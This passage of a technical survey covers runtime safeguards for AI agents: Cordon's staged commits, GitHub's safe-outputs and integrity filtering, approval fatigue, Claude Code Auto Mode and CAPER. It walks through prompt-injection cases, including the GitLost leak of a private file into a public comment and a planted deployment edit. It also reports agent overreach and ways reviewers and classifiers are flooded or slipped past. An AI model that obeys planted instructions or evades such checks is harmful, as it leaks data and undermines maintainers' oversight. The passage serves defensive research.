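Taken literally, the rule would also stop a harmless message about the outage, unless the policy allowed it or a person approved it. Cordon treats a result as derived from a secret even when the secret no longer appears in it. A summary of the log that leaves out the key therefore has the same lineage as one that includes it.

### Crashes in the middle of a commit

The harness may crash after sending a message but before recording that it did so. When it restarts, its records don't show whether the message was sent. If it sends the message again, the team may get it twice or a customer may pay twice, but if it doesn't, the message may never arrive.

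Cordon prepares for this by writing a manifest before it commits, listing the file changes, deletions and outgoing actions it is about to carry out. After a crash, its response depends on how far the transaction had got. If the agent had prepared actions but run none, Cordon aborts. If a command was partly finished, a person has to review it. If Cordon was validating, it validates again. If it had already written the manifest, it compares the manifest with the staged files, finishes the commit if they match, and rolls back if they don't.

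Cordon leaves pending outgoing actions as they are and does not resend a dispatched one unless it has evidence that the first attempt failed. The idempotency key helps only if the receiving service uses it to ignore duplicates. If the service does not, Stonebraker and colleagues suggest querying it to find out whether the request went through, and calling in a person if the result is unclear.

Other recent systems handle retries in similar ways. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a runtime that blocks an automatic retry until it has enough evidence of what happened to the original. In *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), the runtime reserves one exact action before carrying it out. It returns the stored receipt for an identical retry and refuses a retry that changes the action under the same identifier. None of this guarantees that every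 action happens exactly once. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) points out that even an outbox and a receiver that ignores duplicates do not provide that guarantee across different kinds of service.

### How well Cordon did

The 45 harmful workflows described earlier combine nine categories of existing defence with five kinds of risk: writes to sensitive files, the same writes hidden inside commands, messages containing secrets, commands that send out data derived from secrets, and mass deletions. Without any defence, all 45 workflows committed their harmful effects. Cordon stopped all 45 before commit, while the imitations of existing defences stopped 14.

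Cordon's perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks. Chen and colleagues wrote the workflows and the imitations, and they defined violations using Cordon's nine invariants, so the test partly measures whether Cordon enforces its own rules. All the runs used one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and nobody tried to design an attack against Cordon itself.

The total also doesn't show how much the lineage graph contributed. In one workflow, a helper command adds a line to a configuration file for remote logins. In another, a clean-up command deletes more files than the policy allows. A list of staged changes would catch either one without the graph. The graph matters more when a secret passes through a summary or an encoding.

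When a person approved the risky step, tasks took 31.4 seconds on average, including the wait, compared with 25.6 seconds without Cordon. When the person refused, tasks took 23.6 seconds because Cordon ended them early. Every workflow in this test was risky, so the figures do not show how often Cordon would interrupt ordinary work.

Chen and colleagues tested rollback on five scripted failures, running each three times. Cordon's rollback took a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and the task could resume in all 15 runs. The most thorough Git method, a reset followed by a clean-up, took 21.74 milliseconds and succeeded in 12 runs, failing where a command had changed file permissions. Cordon's rollback is faster because Cordon does most of the work in advance. From the failed step to the end of the check that the task could resume, Cordon was slower, taking 179 milliseconds compared with 111 for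 Git.

On harmless tasks, Cordon made no clear difference to the agent's success rate. The agent scored 87.5% without it and 90% with it on a subset of τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents, and 100% both ways on a subset of Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work. These results are reassuring about ordinary tool use, but the Terminal-Bench subset is unlikely to include many awkward cases, since the agent got everything right even without Cordon.

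Cordon's guarantees cover only actions that pass through it. It runs commands in a sandbox that blocks the network by default, which stops a script from bypassing the outbox over the network. It rejects tools whose effects it can't describe, or records that they crossed the boundary.

### The wider idea of an agentic transaction

*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) applies the term "transaction" more broadly, to any bounded piece of agent work. It defines a transaction as a sequence τ = ⟨*r*<sub>1</sub>, …, *r*<sub>n</sub>⟩, where each step *r*<sub>i</sub> = (*c*<sub>i</sub>, *a*<sub>i</sub>, *f*<sub>i</sub>) consists of the model's context, its action and the feedback it gets. The transaction commits only if it meets the task's conditions. Otherwise the system rolls back its effects or compensates for them.

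They adapt the four classic properties of database transactions. *Atomicity* means effects become visible only if all required steps and checks succeed. *Consistency* means the result fits the task and the evidence, even if the agent would take a different route next time. *Isolation* means agents working at the same time do not invalidate each other's results. *Durability* means the results and the evidence for them outlast the model's context.

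This is mainly a way to get correct work from an unreliable model. Sun and colleagues built a data analysis agent that works in short cycles of exploring, executing and validating. Its validator checks for execution errors, prompts a model to reflect on the work, and uses a small second model to estimate how well the evidence supports each decision. If a check fails, the agent discards that cycle and tries again. When both ran on Qwen3.5, the agent scored 74.6% on 104 data-science tasks and Claude Code scored 64.0%.

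When Sun and colleagues left failed attempts in the agent's workspace and memory, its score on one group of tasks fell from 90.0% to 78.3%. This finding also matters for security, because if a system rolls back the deployment edit but leaves the stranger's request in the model's context, the agent may well make the edit again.

But their validator checks whether the work is correct, while Cordon's also checks whether a source had the authority to cause it. A well-executed deployment edit could therefore pass their validator and fail Cordon's. Their definition of an agentic transaction also permits compensation after the fact, so such a transaction need not hold outgoing messages. The data-analysis tasks do not test this.

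### When the next step needs a reply

Suppose the coding agent can't reproduce the build failure and needs to ask the reporter which compiler version they use. If the harness holds the question in the outbox until the task is complete, the agent waits for a reply that can't come, as does a program that waits for a reply inside a TxOS transaction. Gray described the same problem in 1981, using the example of a travel agent who has to negotiate with airlines, hotels and car-rental companies before the customer's trip is settled. Each booking is a finished transaction for the company concerned, so the travel agent can cancel it but can't erase it.

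Chen and colleagues do not describe what Cordon does in this situation. Atomix returns a made-up acknowledgement that the message is queued. This is enough when the agent only needs to know that the message will go out, as with a confirmation email at the end of a booking, but not when the agent needs to know the compiler version.

Sometimes a later step only needs to pass on a value, such as the address of a comment that doesn't exist yet. *Speculative Interaction Agents* (2026) discusses a method in which the model writes tool calls that refer to the results of calls not yet made. The harness can replace these placeholders with the real values later, but they don't help if the model has to read a result to decide what to do.

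The agent could also guess the answer. In *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026), the model predicts a tool's result, continues from the prediction, and discards that work if the real result differs. This saves time while the call is running, but the call has already gone out. *SPECMEM* (2026) recommends running a predicted call early only if it has no side effects or if the system can buffer or compensate for them. *AOSpec* (2026) runs provisional actions in separate copies of the environment to get real results, but it leaves out effects beyond the file system. Copying the environment can't show how the person who reported the bug would reply to a message.

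The system may let the agent take an action immediately if the action can be cancelled later. Atomix makes hotel and flight reservations immediately, gives the agent the providers' real confirmations, and cancels the reservations if the task fails. Cordon lets commands use the network before commit if they declare that they need it. It routes their traffic through a proxy with a list of permitted hosts and records it. A build could download its dependencies this way, but its requests would reach the server before anyone had judged the task.

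When an agent needs to ask a stranger a question, the best option is to split the task. Stonebraker and colleagues say that an irreversible step must come last in its workflow, and that a step that waits for a person should be its own workflow. The maintainer would therefore review and release the question, and a new transaction would begin when the answer arrived.

The drawback is that the maintainer has to judge the question before seeing the rest of the work. That is easy for a question about a compiler version. But in a long exchange, the maintainer is back to approving one message at a time, and an agent could leak a secret in pieces that each look harmless. To catch this, the system has to carry the lineage graph from one transaction to the next. It also has to treat the answer as untrusted, since it comes from the same stranger who filed the issue. If the maintainer later rejects the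 repair, the question will already have been sent.

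## Letting the agent propose writes without permission to make them

An outbox does little good if the agent can send the message some other way. The surest way to prevent that is to give the agent no write credentials. *Privilege separation* for agents divides the work between two processes. One runs the model and reads untrusted text, but can only add requests to a list, such as a request to post a particular comment. The other holds the write credentials, checks the requests and carries out those that pass.

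An attacker who takes over the agent cannot post, push or delete anything directly, but can still influence the list of proposed writes. Security therefore depends heavily on how the other process checks that list.

The most detailed public example is GitHub Agentic Workflows, which GitHub (2026) released as a public preview in June. It runs agents such as Claude, Codex and Copilot inside GitHub Actions, GitHub's system for running programs when something happens in a repository. A maintainer describes the task in a text file, and settings at the top of the file control what the agent may read and write. A compiler turns this file into a series of jobs, each with its own permissions.

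### An agent with no secrets in its container

Everything in a GitHub Actions run normally shares one machine, and any process there can read the credentials stored in the machine's settings and configuration files. GitHub's *Under the hood* explains that a hijacked agent with a shell could search the machine for these credentials and upload them or hide them in a public comment.

GitHub therefore runs the agent in its own container and keeps the credentials in separate programs outside it. A proxy adds the model provider's key to each query. A gateway holds the credentials for the agent's tools, including the token for reading from GitHub. A firewall limits which internet addresses the agent can reach. The agent still needs the machine's compilers and scripts, so the container includes a read-only view of the machine's files, with empty directories in place of selected paths.

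GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) states the main rule formally. For every workflow,

permissions(agent job) ∩ {issues:write, pull-requests:write, contents:write, …} = ∅.

The specification also requires that the agent be unable to obtain the write credentials at any point during its run. This is stricter than denying the job write permissions, because an agent in a job without them can still find a token in a log file.

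"No secrets" here means that the agent holds no credentials. It can still read private documents, because the gateway fetches them with its own token and passes on the contents.

### From a request to a write

To change something on GitHub, the agent calls a tool on the *safe-outputs server*. The server checks that the request has the right form and adds it to a file, one request per line. The server has no access to GitHub's interface for making changes, so the request doesn't take effect yet.

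A later request may refer to something that doesn't exist yet, such as an issue the agent has asked to create. The agent uses a temporary identifier for it, which the write job replaces with the real number. This is the placeholder method described in the previous section.

After the agent exits, GitHub Actions stores the file and passes it to the later jobs. The specification forbids sending requests through shared files, network connections or environment variables, because the stored file provides an audit log and evidence of tampering.

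A *threat-detection job* then scans the proposed writes for suspicious content. The detector can fail, as it did in July on GitHub's own project. According to GitHub's *[review] feat* (2026), the system treated the failure as a possible threat, moved the proposed code into a separate pull request (a proposal to merge changes) and flagged it for manual review. This kept the code out of the project until someone had looked at it.

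Finally, a *write job* makes the changes. It limits the type and number of writes and removes malicious links, injected commands and text that looks like a credential. Each job should have only the permissions it needs. For example, a job that creates issues should not be able to write pull requests.

None of these steps requires a person. GitHub argues in the specification that manual approval creates bottlenecks and defeats the purpose of automation. Maintainers can run a workflow in "staged mode", which simulates and summarises its writes without creating anything on GitHub. Outside that mode, a comment becomes public as soon as the write job posts it. A pull request leaves more time for a check, since its code normally takes effect only after someone merges it.

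### The build repair, setting by setting

Suppose the maintainers in the running example set up a workflow that may open a pull request and post a comment. GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* documents the settings that control the code change:

| Setting | Default | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|
| `max` | One pull request per run | The agent cannot flood the project with proposals |
| `base-branch` and `allowed-base-branches` | The branch the workflow is running on, or the one its pull request targets | The agent cannot aim its change at a release branch unless the maintainers have listed it |
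| `draft` | Draft | The agent cannot mark its own proposal as ready |
| `max-patch-files` and `max-patch-size` | 100 files and 1,024 KB | The write job refuses a larger change |
| `protected-files` | Blocked | The write job refuses changes to dependency lists, agents' instruction files and hidden top-level directories such as `.github/` |
| `allowed-files` | No restriction | If the maintainers list only the source directory, the write job refuses a change that touches anything else |
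| `excluded-files` | None | If the maintainers list the deployment file, the system drops that edit and keeps the repair |

The comment's destination is similarly restricted. By default, the comment goes to the issue that started the run, and the write job takes that issue's number from GitHub's record of the event. The agent can choose another issue only if the maintainers have set the target to "any".

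The agent reads the issue, repairs the source code and edits the deployment file, all in its own copy of the repository. It then requests a pull request and a comment. If the deployment file is in `.github/`, the default rule blocks the pull request. The repair is lost along with the deployment edit, because the two are in the same set of changes. The write job also cancels the comment, so the agent doesn't announce a fix that nobody has received. The maintainers could choose a milder policy, under which the write job creates an issue so that a person can review the change.

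If the deployment file is somewhere else, say `deploy/production.yaml`, none of the default rules protects it, and the pull request contains both the repair and the deployment edit. The maintainers can prevent this with `allowed-files` or `excluded-files`, but only if they anticipate the file. GitHub's default rules also obstruct some legitimate repairs, because fixing a broken build often requires changing a protected dependency list such as `package.json`.

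Protecting agents' instruction files helps against attacks like those in *GitInject*, because a hijacked agent then cannot easily plant one for the next agent to load.

The write job also handles edits that the maintainers make while the agent is working. It fetches the latest version of the target branch and tries to merge the agent's changes into it. If they conflict, it opens the pull request from the older version where the agent started, and GitHub shows the conflicts for a person to resolve. By default, the pull request does not start the project's automatic builds and tests. This gives a maintainer time to look for harmful scripts before running them, but the first reader has no test results.

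### Choosing what the agent may read

Safe outputs limit what can leave the agent. *Integrity filtering* limits what reaches it, which is why GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* calls the two methods duals. The filter doesn't look for suspicious wording. It goes by who wrote an item and whether a maintainer has vetted it, and it assigns one of five levels:

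- *merged*: merged pull requests, and commits on the project's default branch
- *approved*: items from the repository's owners, members and collaborators, and everything in a private repository
- *unapproved*: items from other contributors, including first-time contributors to the project
- *none*: items from people with no history in the project
- *blocked*: items from users the maintainers have banned

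A workflow sets a minimum level, and the gateway removes anything lower from the results of the agent's GitHub tools. GitHub sets the minimum at "approved" for public repositories unless the maintainers choose another. Private repositories have no filter by default.

An attacker could try to get around the filter by having a run that accepts strangers' text save a note in the agent's memory for a stricter run to read. GitHub therefore keeps a separate branch of that memory for each level and lets only runs at that level write to it.

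In the running example, the default would hide the stranger's issue from the agent. That stops the deployment request, but it also hides the bug report. This is a serious drawback because strangers report bugs through issues, which are also where Nakibly and Babo found most of their attacks. GitHub suggests a lower minimum for agents that sort community issues. For agents that must see everything, such as spam detectors, it advises reviewing the outputs before applying them.

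The maintainer could instead approve this one issue. GitHub lets maintainers do this with a label or, if they enable the feature, an emoji reaction such as a thumbs-up. Other labels and reactions lower an item's level and override the approval.

But approval raises the level of the whole issue. The maintainer may have meant only that the bug report was worth investigating, yet the agent receives the deployment request with it. If the request is in a hidden comment, the maintainer could approve it without seeing it. The filter also checks only for the label, so the reporter could edit the text afterwards and keep the approval.

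GitHub Next also acknowledges that an attacker who takes over a maintainer's account can post at the "approved" level. The filter doesn't protect private information either. At the time of GitHub Next's post, the workflows recorded which data came from private repositories but did not stop the agent from publishing it.

### GitLost

On 6 July 2026, Noma Security published an attack that exploited this gap. Levi's *GitLost* describes a workflow that started when someone assigned an issue in a public repository. The agent could read the issue, read other repositories, including private ones, and comment on the issue. Noma's researchers filed an issue containing a planted request, and the agent posted the contents of a file from a private repository in a public comment.

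The restrictions on writing all held. MCP Directory's *GitLost* examined the published configuration and found that the agent had a read-only token and permission to post a comment. The agent never changed the private repository. It proposed the comment through the safe-outputs server, and the separate write job posted it on the issue that had started the run. There was no obvious reason for the content checks to block the comment, because the private file contained ordinary text with no link or password. The threat-detection job was also in place but did not stop the comment.

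Integrity filtering may have played little part in Noma's test. Noma owned the test repository, and the filter counts an owner's issue as approved, so it would have let the issue through if the researchers filed it from the owner's account. The default filter would have applied to a stranger's issue in a public repository, so an attacker might have needed a maintainer to approve the issue or a workflow with a lower minimum integrity level. The test is therefore better evidence about the checks on outgoing comments than about the filter.

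People disagreed about whether this was a flaw in GitHub's product. Several developers objected that the researchers had made the leak possible themselves by giving the agent a token for private repositories. According to GitHub's documentation, the agent can by default read only the current repository and public ones, and it needs extra credentials to read other private repositories. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* also blames a workflow with too many permissions, as well as a guardrail the researchers could bypass.

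The objection is fair about the defaults. But an organisation could easily make the same choice, since one token for all its repositories is more convenient than one for each. The design should still offer some protection even then, because GitHub lists the abuse of legitimate channels among the attacks the architecture is meant to withstand.

The write policy made this problem worse, because agents with access to more private data had fewer restrictions on where they could send it. According to an older version of GitHub's documentation, a workflow with permission to read all repositories automatically got a policy that accepted every write to the agent's other tool servers, including safe outputs. A workflow that could read only certain repositories got a narrower policy. The configuration that MCP Directory examined also has a rule that accepts every write.

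### A permitted kind of write with forbidden contents

GitLost shows that a write can be of a permitted kind and still contain something it should not. Rules about the kind of write limit which operation the agent performs, how many times it does so, and on what target, and the comment in GitLost complied with all three limits.

A better scan of the text would help only sometimes, because the same words would be harmless if they had been copied from a public file. To tell the difference, the write job would need a record of where the words came from, such as the lineage graph that Chen and colleagues built into Cordon to catch leaks in which each step looks safe on its own.

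A workflow's author can also prevent the leak without tracing the text. The simplest way is to give the agent a token that works only in the current repository, so that it has no other private files to publish. If the task requires those files, a person could approve each public comment, but that brings back the bottleneck GitHub wanted to avoid. The author could also split the task so that the agent that reads private files can reply only in private.

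These remedies don't help with the deployment edit in the running example, because it involves no private information and the agent needs nothing outside the current repository to make it. A workflow that is safe from GitLost can therefore still let a stranger propose where the project's releases go.

### What changed after the disclosure

Noma told GitHub about the attack before publishing it. In July, The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported that there was no code fix and that GitHub had not yet documented the flaw. MCP Directory added that GitHub had not answered a request for comment from the technology news site *The Register*, and that the remedy Noma and GitHub had discussed was to change the documentation.

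GitHub's *feat* (2026), a code change merged six days after Levi's post, lets authors opt out of two protections against this kind of leak, in which data moves from private repositories to public places. One overrides which repositories a run can read, apparently limiting it to public ones. The other seems to check whether the destination of a write is public. It isn't clear that the change was a response to the attack, because the gateway's specification already included both protections and the change's description does not mention GitLost.

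An author can switch off both protections completely or exempt particular tool servers from the check on destinations. The compiler rejects the complete opt-out in strict mode, which is the default. This handles exceptions sensibly, because an author who needs to publish private data has to say so in the workflow file, where others can see it.

A rule that only distinguishes private from public places is still coarse. Suppose an agent copies a confidential security report from one private repository into another that the whole company can read. The rule would allow the copy because both repositories are private, even though most of the people who can now read the report had no right to see it.

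## What a reviewer must see to judge a change

In the GitLost attack, the comment passed every check because nothing in its text showed that the words came from a private file. A careful reviewer given the same information could also have approved it.

Review systems differ in who judges a change, what evidence the judge has, and when the judgement happens. The judge can be the user, a set of fixed rules, a second model or the agent itself. The evidence can be the text of a command, a prediction of its effects or a record of its actual effects. The systems described so far combine these in different ways:

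| System | Who judges | Evidence | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary permission prompt | The user | The text of the command | Before the command runs |
| YoloFS | The agent, then the user | Observed file changes | After each command, and again before commit |
| Cordon | Fixed rules, with a person for some actions | Staged changes, unsent messages and their lineage | Before the whole task commits |
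| GoEX | The user | The outcome | Usually after the effect has happened |

Replacing a human reviewer with a second model does not improve the evidence, because a model that reads only the command lacks the same information as a person who reads only the command.

### How people answer permission prompts

Users of Claude Code approve nearly all of its permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the approval rate at 93%, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put it at 97%. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they do push back on some kinds of request.

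Many users avoid some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off.

To measure attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. This decline in attention is called approval fatigue.

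The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so the 13.6% may be too low for developers at work. Low stakes are less likely to explain the decline, because they were equally low throughout. Anthropic published the study to support making its own automated reviewer the default, so independent evidence would be useful.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed users of coding agents about how often they approved seven types of action without close review. The researchers recruited participants through social media and the survey platform Prolific in August and September 2026. They kept 203 of 583 submissions and rejected the others, mostly because people had answered implausibly fast.

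Sixty-four percent said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among people who carefully reviewed the agent's code, 61% often did this, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. Among people who knew of a security incident or a worrying practice, 70% often did, compared with 43% of those who knew of neither.

In a survey, people who inspected diffs, which show the lines a change adds and removes, were more careful about several risky actions, including changes to deployment settings. Wu, Wermke and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. The survey cannot establish this, because people who are already careful may be more likely to read diffs.

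The answers are also self-reported, the sample was not random, and 64% of respondents lived in the United States. The survey did not ask about rules that approve actions in advance. Quick approval of a familiar, low-risk command can be reasonable, so the 64% figure for quick approval is not an error rate.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern among 107 software practitioners who answered questions about permissions. Just under half said they read requests carefully, and a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster.

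### Fewer prompts are not enough

One remedy is to ask the person only about the actions that matter. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. In one version, a model approved eight actions and referred the other ten to the person, including all seven that went beyond the task.

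The referrals were well chosen, but Salerno and colleagues report that the 113 participants explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions when the agent asked. Letting people write standing rules in advance worked even worse, partly because they chose "ask me" for most of the rules.

An attacker may also flood the approver with requests. In simulations with artificial approvers, *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) found that this always worked when the number of requests was unlimited, and still worked 45% to 60% of the time when it was limited.

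User review contributed to 105 of the 290 incidents and flaws that Zhong and colleagues collected. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action. For example, a prompt might show `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but can run anything the script contains.

### The same command in two projects

In an example from *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile a project, and the agent proposes `make clean && make`. The program `make` reads its instructions from the project's `Makefile`. By convention, `make clean` deletes the results of earlier builds, and `make` then rebuilds the project.

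The same request and command have different effects in two workspaces because each `Makefile` defines "clean" differently. One deletes the `build` directory, while the other deletes the source code and the `.git` directory, which contains the project's history.

A reviewer who sees only the request and the command cannot tell the two cases apart, as in the formal argument by Chen and colleagues. The reviewer could open the `Makefile`, but it may call a script that calls another script, or run a compiled program that is hard to read.

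A reviewer needs to see both the effect of a change and the user's request, because the effect alone doesn't always show whether the change is correct. Deleting the source directory, for example, would be correct if the user had asked to remove obsolete code.

### Claude Code's Auto Mode

Auto Mode is Anthropic's response to approval fatigue. It replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a second model that allows or blocks actions. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan start in this mode from version 2.1.283 onward.

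Many actions never reach the classifier. Read-only tools run immediately, as do actions that the user's own narrow rules allow. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because the user can review them later through version control. The classifier examines the rest, including shell commands and web requests. It first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement, then reasons at more length about anything it flagged. If it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code prompts the user.

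The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or tool results. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence the classifier's decision, and text planted in an issue can't reach the classifier directly. A separate scanner checks tool results for planted instructions and warns the agent about them.

The disadvantage is that the classifier has little information about sources. In Anthropic's example, an agent refers to a job the user never named, and the classifier cannot determine whether the agent found the name in a query or made it up.

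In the running example, the classifier would not examine the deployment edit if the agent used its ordinary editing tool, because the file is inside the project. If the agent made the same edit with a shell command, the classifier's input would include the maintainer's instruction to fix the failure described in the issue, but not the issue itself. It might classify the edit as going beyond that instruction, but nothing in its input would show that a stranger had asked for the edit.

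Estimates of how well Auto Mode works vary widely between tests. On 10,000 actions from Anthropic staff, its classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent to it. For example, "clean up the PR" does not authorise an agent to overwrite a branch's history.

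In the experiment with 1,053 testers, Auto Mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic also commissioned a test in which none of 720 planted-instruction attacks succeeded against its newest models in Auto Mode. Even without permission checks, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against those models, so Auto Mode had almost nothing to prevent in this test.

An independent stress test, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), gave much worse results. It used 128 prompts in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted target, extent or risk was not. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and Auto Mode let through 81.0% of those it should have stopped.

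Over a third of the actions were project edits that skipped the classifier. Of the 160 actions it examined, the classifier missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the others. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's figure of 17% to their deliberately ambiguous tasks. Anthropic has strengthened the classifier since their test in April, but that doesn't help with edits that skip it.

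### How CAPER gathers its evidence

CAPER, the system that Wu, Chen and colleagues built, runs each shell command before deciding whether to allow it. The agent works in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and, in this case, no network access. For each command, CAPER follows five steps:

1. It takes a snapshot of the container.
2. It runs the command while a tracing tool records which files it touches, which programs it starts and which addresses it tries to contact. It holds back the command's output from the agent.
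3. It condenses the trace into an *effects report*. This lists lasting file changes, attempted connections, printed output and reads of protected files such as credentials.
4. A second model, the approver, reads the user's task, the history of the session, the command and the effects report. It then allows or blocks the command.
5. If the approver allows the command, CAPER keeps the changed container and gives the agent the output. If the approver blocks it, CAPER restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason, so that it can try something safer.

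CAPER keeps the result of the run it observed, so an allowed command runs only once. The approver therefore judges the change that will take effect, rather than the result of a trial run.

Most of the trace is noise, such as the system loading its standard libraries, so it needs to be condensed. In one of the tests below, the typical trace was 62.5 kilobytes and the typical report was 0.9 kilobytes. The report includes a diff for small text files. For output and connections, it lists the files the same process had read beforehand, since the data may have come from them. It also gives the number of events omitted.

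In one test, the agent ran a project script that was supposed to check dependencies. The script read a credentials file and tried to contact three outside addresses. Neither action was visible in the command, but the effects report listed both, and the approver blocked the command.

In another case, the user asked the agent to deploy a project by running a compiled program. The program also replaced a source file with a one-line comment. Auto Mode allowed the program. With CAPER, the approver saw the replacement in the diff and blocked the program, and the agent then deployed the project by copying the files itself.

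### Two sets of tasks

Wu, Chen and colleagues tested CAPER on 682 of the 716 tasks in SABER, a collection that Hu, Tang and colleagues (*SABER*, 2026) built to measure how safely coding agents work. Each task is a small project with a reasonable request and a trap. The trap may be a planted instruction, a tempting but dangerous shortcut, or a warning in the project that makes the requested action unsafe. SABER detects harm mainly by applying rules to the commands that ran and the changes they made, and uses a language model to check for harm that the rules miss.

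The 682 tasks are those that need only a shell. Wu, Chen and colleagues also corrected SABER rules that raised false alarms, such as one that classified listing scheduled jobs as installing a job. CAPER had the lowest rate of harm before and after the corrections.

The second set, YoloFS-Ext, includes 102 dangerous tasks written for 13 projects from the YoloFS tests. In each, the user asks the agent to run a tool that does its job but also deletes or overwrites a file the request doesn't mention. The harmful code may be in a script, a `Makefile`, a chain of scripts or a compiled program. Every dangerous task has a harmless twin with the same request, command and project files, and only the tool's code differs, so blocking the tool in the twin counts as a mistake.

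The agent in every run in the table was GLM-5.3-Flash. The four text-based reviewers are a rule-based checker called CARE and three models trained to spot unsafe content or actions.

| Reviewer | SABER: harm | SABER: safe completion | YoloFS-Ext: harm | YoloFS-Ext: safe completion | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 57.4% | 71.6% | 17.6% | – |
| Four text-based reviewers | 15.0–18.8% | 44.7–53.1% | 62.7–94.1% | 2.0–18.6% | 0–15.7% |
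| Claude Code Auto Mode | 14.8% | 44.0% | 62.7% | 7.8% | 3.9% |
| YoloFS | 21.2% | 54.1% | 35.3% | 22.5% | – |
| CAPER inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 45.5% | 6.9% | 40.2% | 2.0% |
| CAPER | 6.7% | 48.6% | 7.8% | 60.8% | 1.0% |

Blocking many commands did not make up for poor evidence. TS-Guard, one of the text-based models, blocked 39% of all commands in YoloFS-Ext but blocked the harmful command in only 9% of the dangerous tasks. It also blocked the corresponding command in 9% of the harmless twins, so it did no better than chance at telling the two apart.

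In the closest comparison with Auto Mode, CAPER replaced Claude Code's built-in classifier and the agent stayed the same. Harm on YoloFS-Ext fell from 62.7% to 6.9%, a drop far too large to be luck. The drop on SABER, from 14.8% to 10.0%, is less certain because each system attempted each task only once. Both reviewers used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna rather than the model Anthropic uses for its classifier, so the figures compare the two designs, and Auto Mode as users get it may do better or worse.

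CAPER's approver also had drawbacks. On SABER, it blocked at least one command in 79% of the tasks, and the agent safely completed fewer tasks than it did with no reviewer. Some of the remaining tasks ended in a sensible refusal, but the share that ended with neither harm nor a safe outcome rose from about 14% to about 25%.

SABER has no matching harmless cases, so it can't show how many of those blocks were mistakes. The 1.0% rate comes only from YoloFS-Ext, whose harmless tools do nothing suspicious. It would probably be higher for legitimate commands that delete many files or read credentials.

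The delay was modest. The approver typically took about three seconds to decide. The snapshot and tracing added half a second for an allowed command and a second and a half for a blocked one. Model costs rose from 0.6 to 1.9 US cents per SABER task.

### Predicted and observed effects

It would be simpler to have a model read the scripts and predict what a command will do, without running it. Wu, Chen and colleagues tried this on YoloFS-Ext. The predicting model could follow references from one file to another up to three levels deep, but it couldn't read compiled programs. The approver was the same in every row of this table, and always had the history of the session:

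| Further evidence | Harm | Safe completion | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 44.1% | 61.8% |
| Predicted effects | 3.9% | 60.8% | 61.8% |
| Observed effects | 7.8% | 60.8% | 1.0% |
| Observed effects, without diffs | 13.7% | 61.8% | 2.9% |

The approver prevented harm in only four more tasks with predictions than with observations. But the predictions left uncertainty, and the approver responded by blocking most of the harmless twins too, including every one with a compiled program. So many false alarms would give users a strong reason to switch the system off.

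Diffs mattered most when a tool overwrote a file. Without them, the approver saw only that the file's size had changed, and harmful overwrites rose from three to ten. The deployment edit in the running example would be even harder to judge without a diff, because changing the release target might alter only a few characters.

A less capable approver allowed more harm when it had better evidence. When Wu, Chen and colleagues gave such a model observed effects, its false blocks fell from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. The model had apparently been preventing harm largely by blocking too much.

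The approver did best when it saw only the command and the observed effects, without the request or history. Harm was then 1.0%, and the approver blocked no twins. This result is more a warning about the tasks than a reason to withhold the request and history. In YoloFS-Ext, the tool always destroys a file unrelated to the request, so the damage looks wrong by itself. Like the original YoloFS tests, these tasks show whether a reviewer notices side effects, not whether it can tell who had the right to request a change.

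### Showing the agent what it has done

YoloFS also observes a command's file changes, but it reports them to the agent afterwards and relies on the agent to undo any damage. In the YoloFS-Ext tests, the agent undid something in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks, and only three of those ended in harm. It undid nothing in the other 36, and 33 of them ended in harm.

Undoing the damage also left much of the work unfinished. The agent safely completed 22.5% of the dangerous tasks with YoloFS, compared with 60.8% with CAPER, which rolls back just the blocked command and explains why. On SABER, harm was slightly higher with YoloFS than with no reviewer. Wu, Chen and colleagues attribute this to credentials that the agent had sent and could not take back, though the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

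They conclude that somebody other than the agent should judge the effects, and do so before commit. The test can't show whether both conditions are needed, because CAPER differs from YoloFS in both who judges and when. An independent approver that reviewed YoloFS's staged changes after each command might prevent damage to files just as well.

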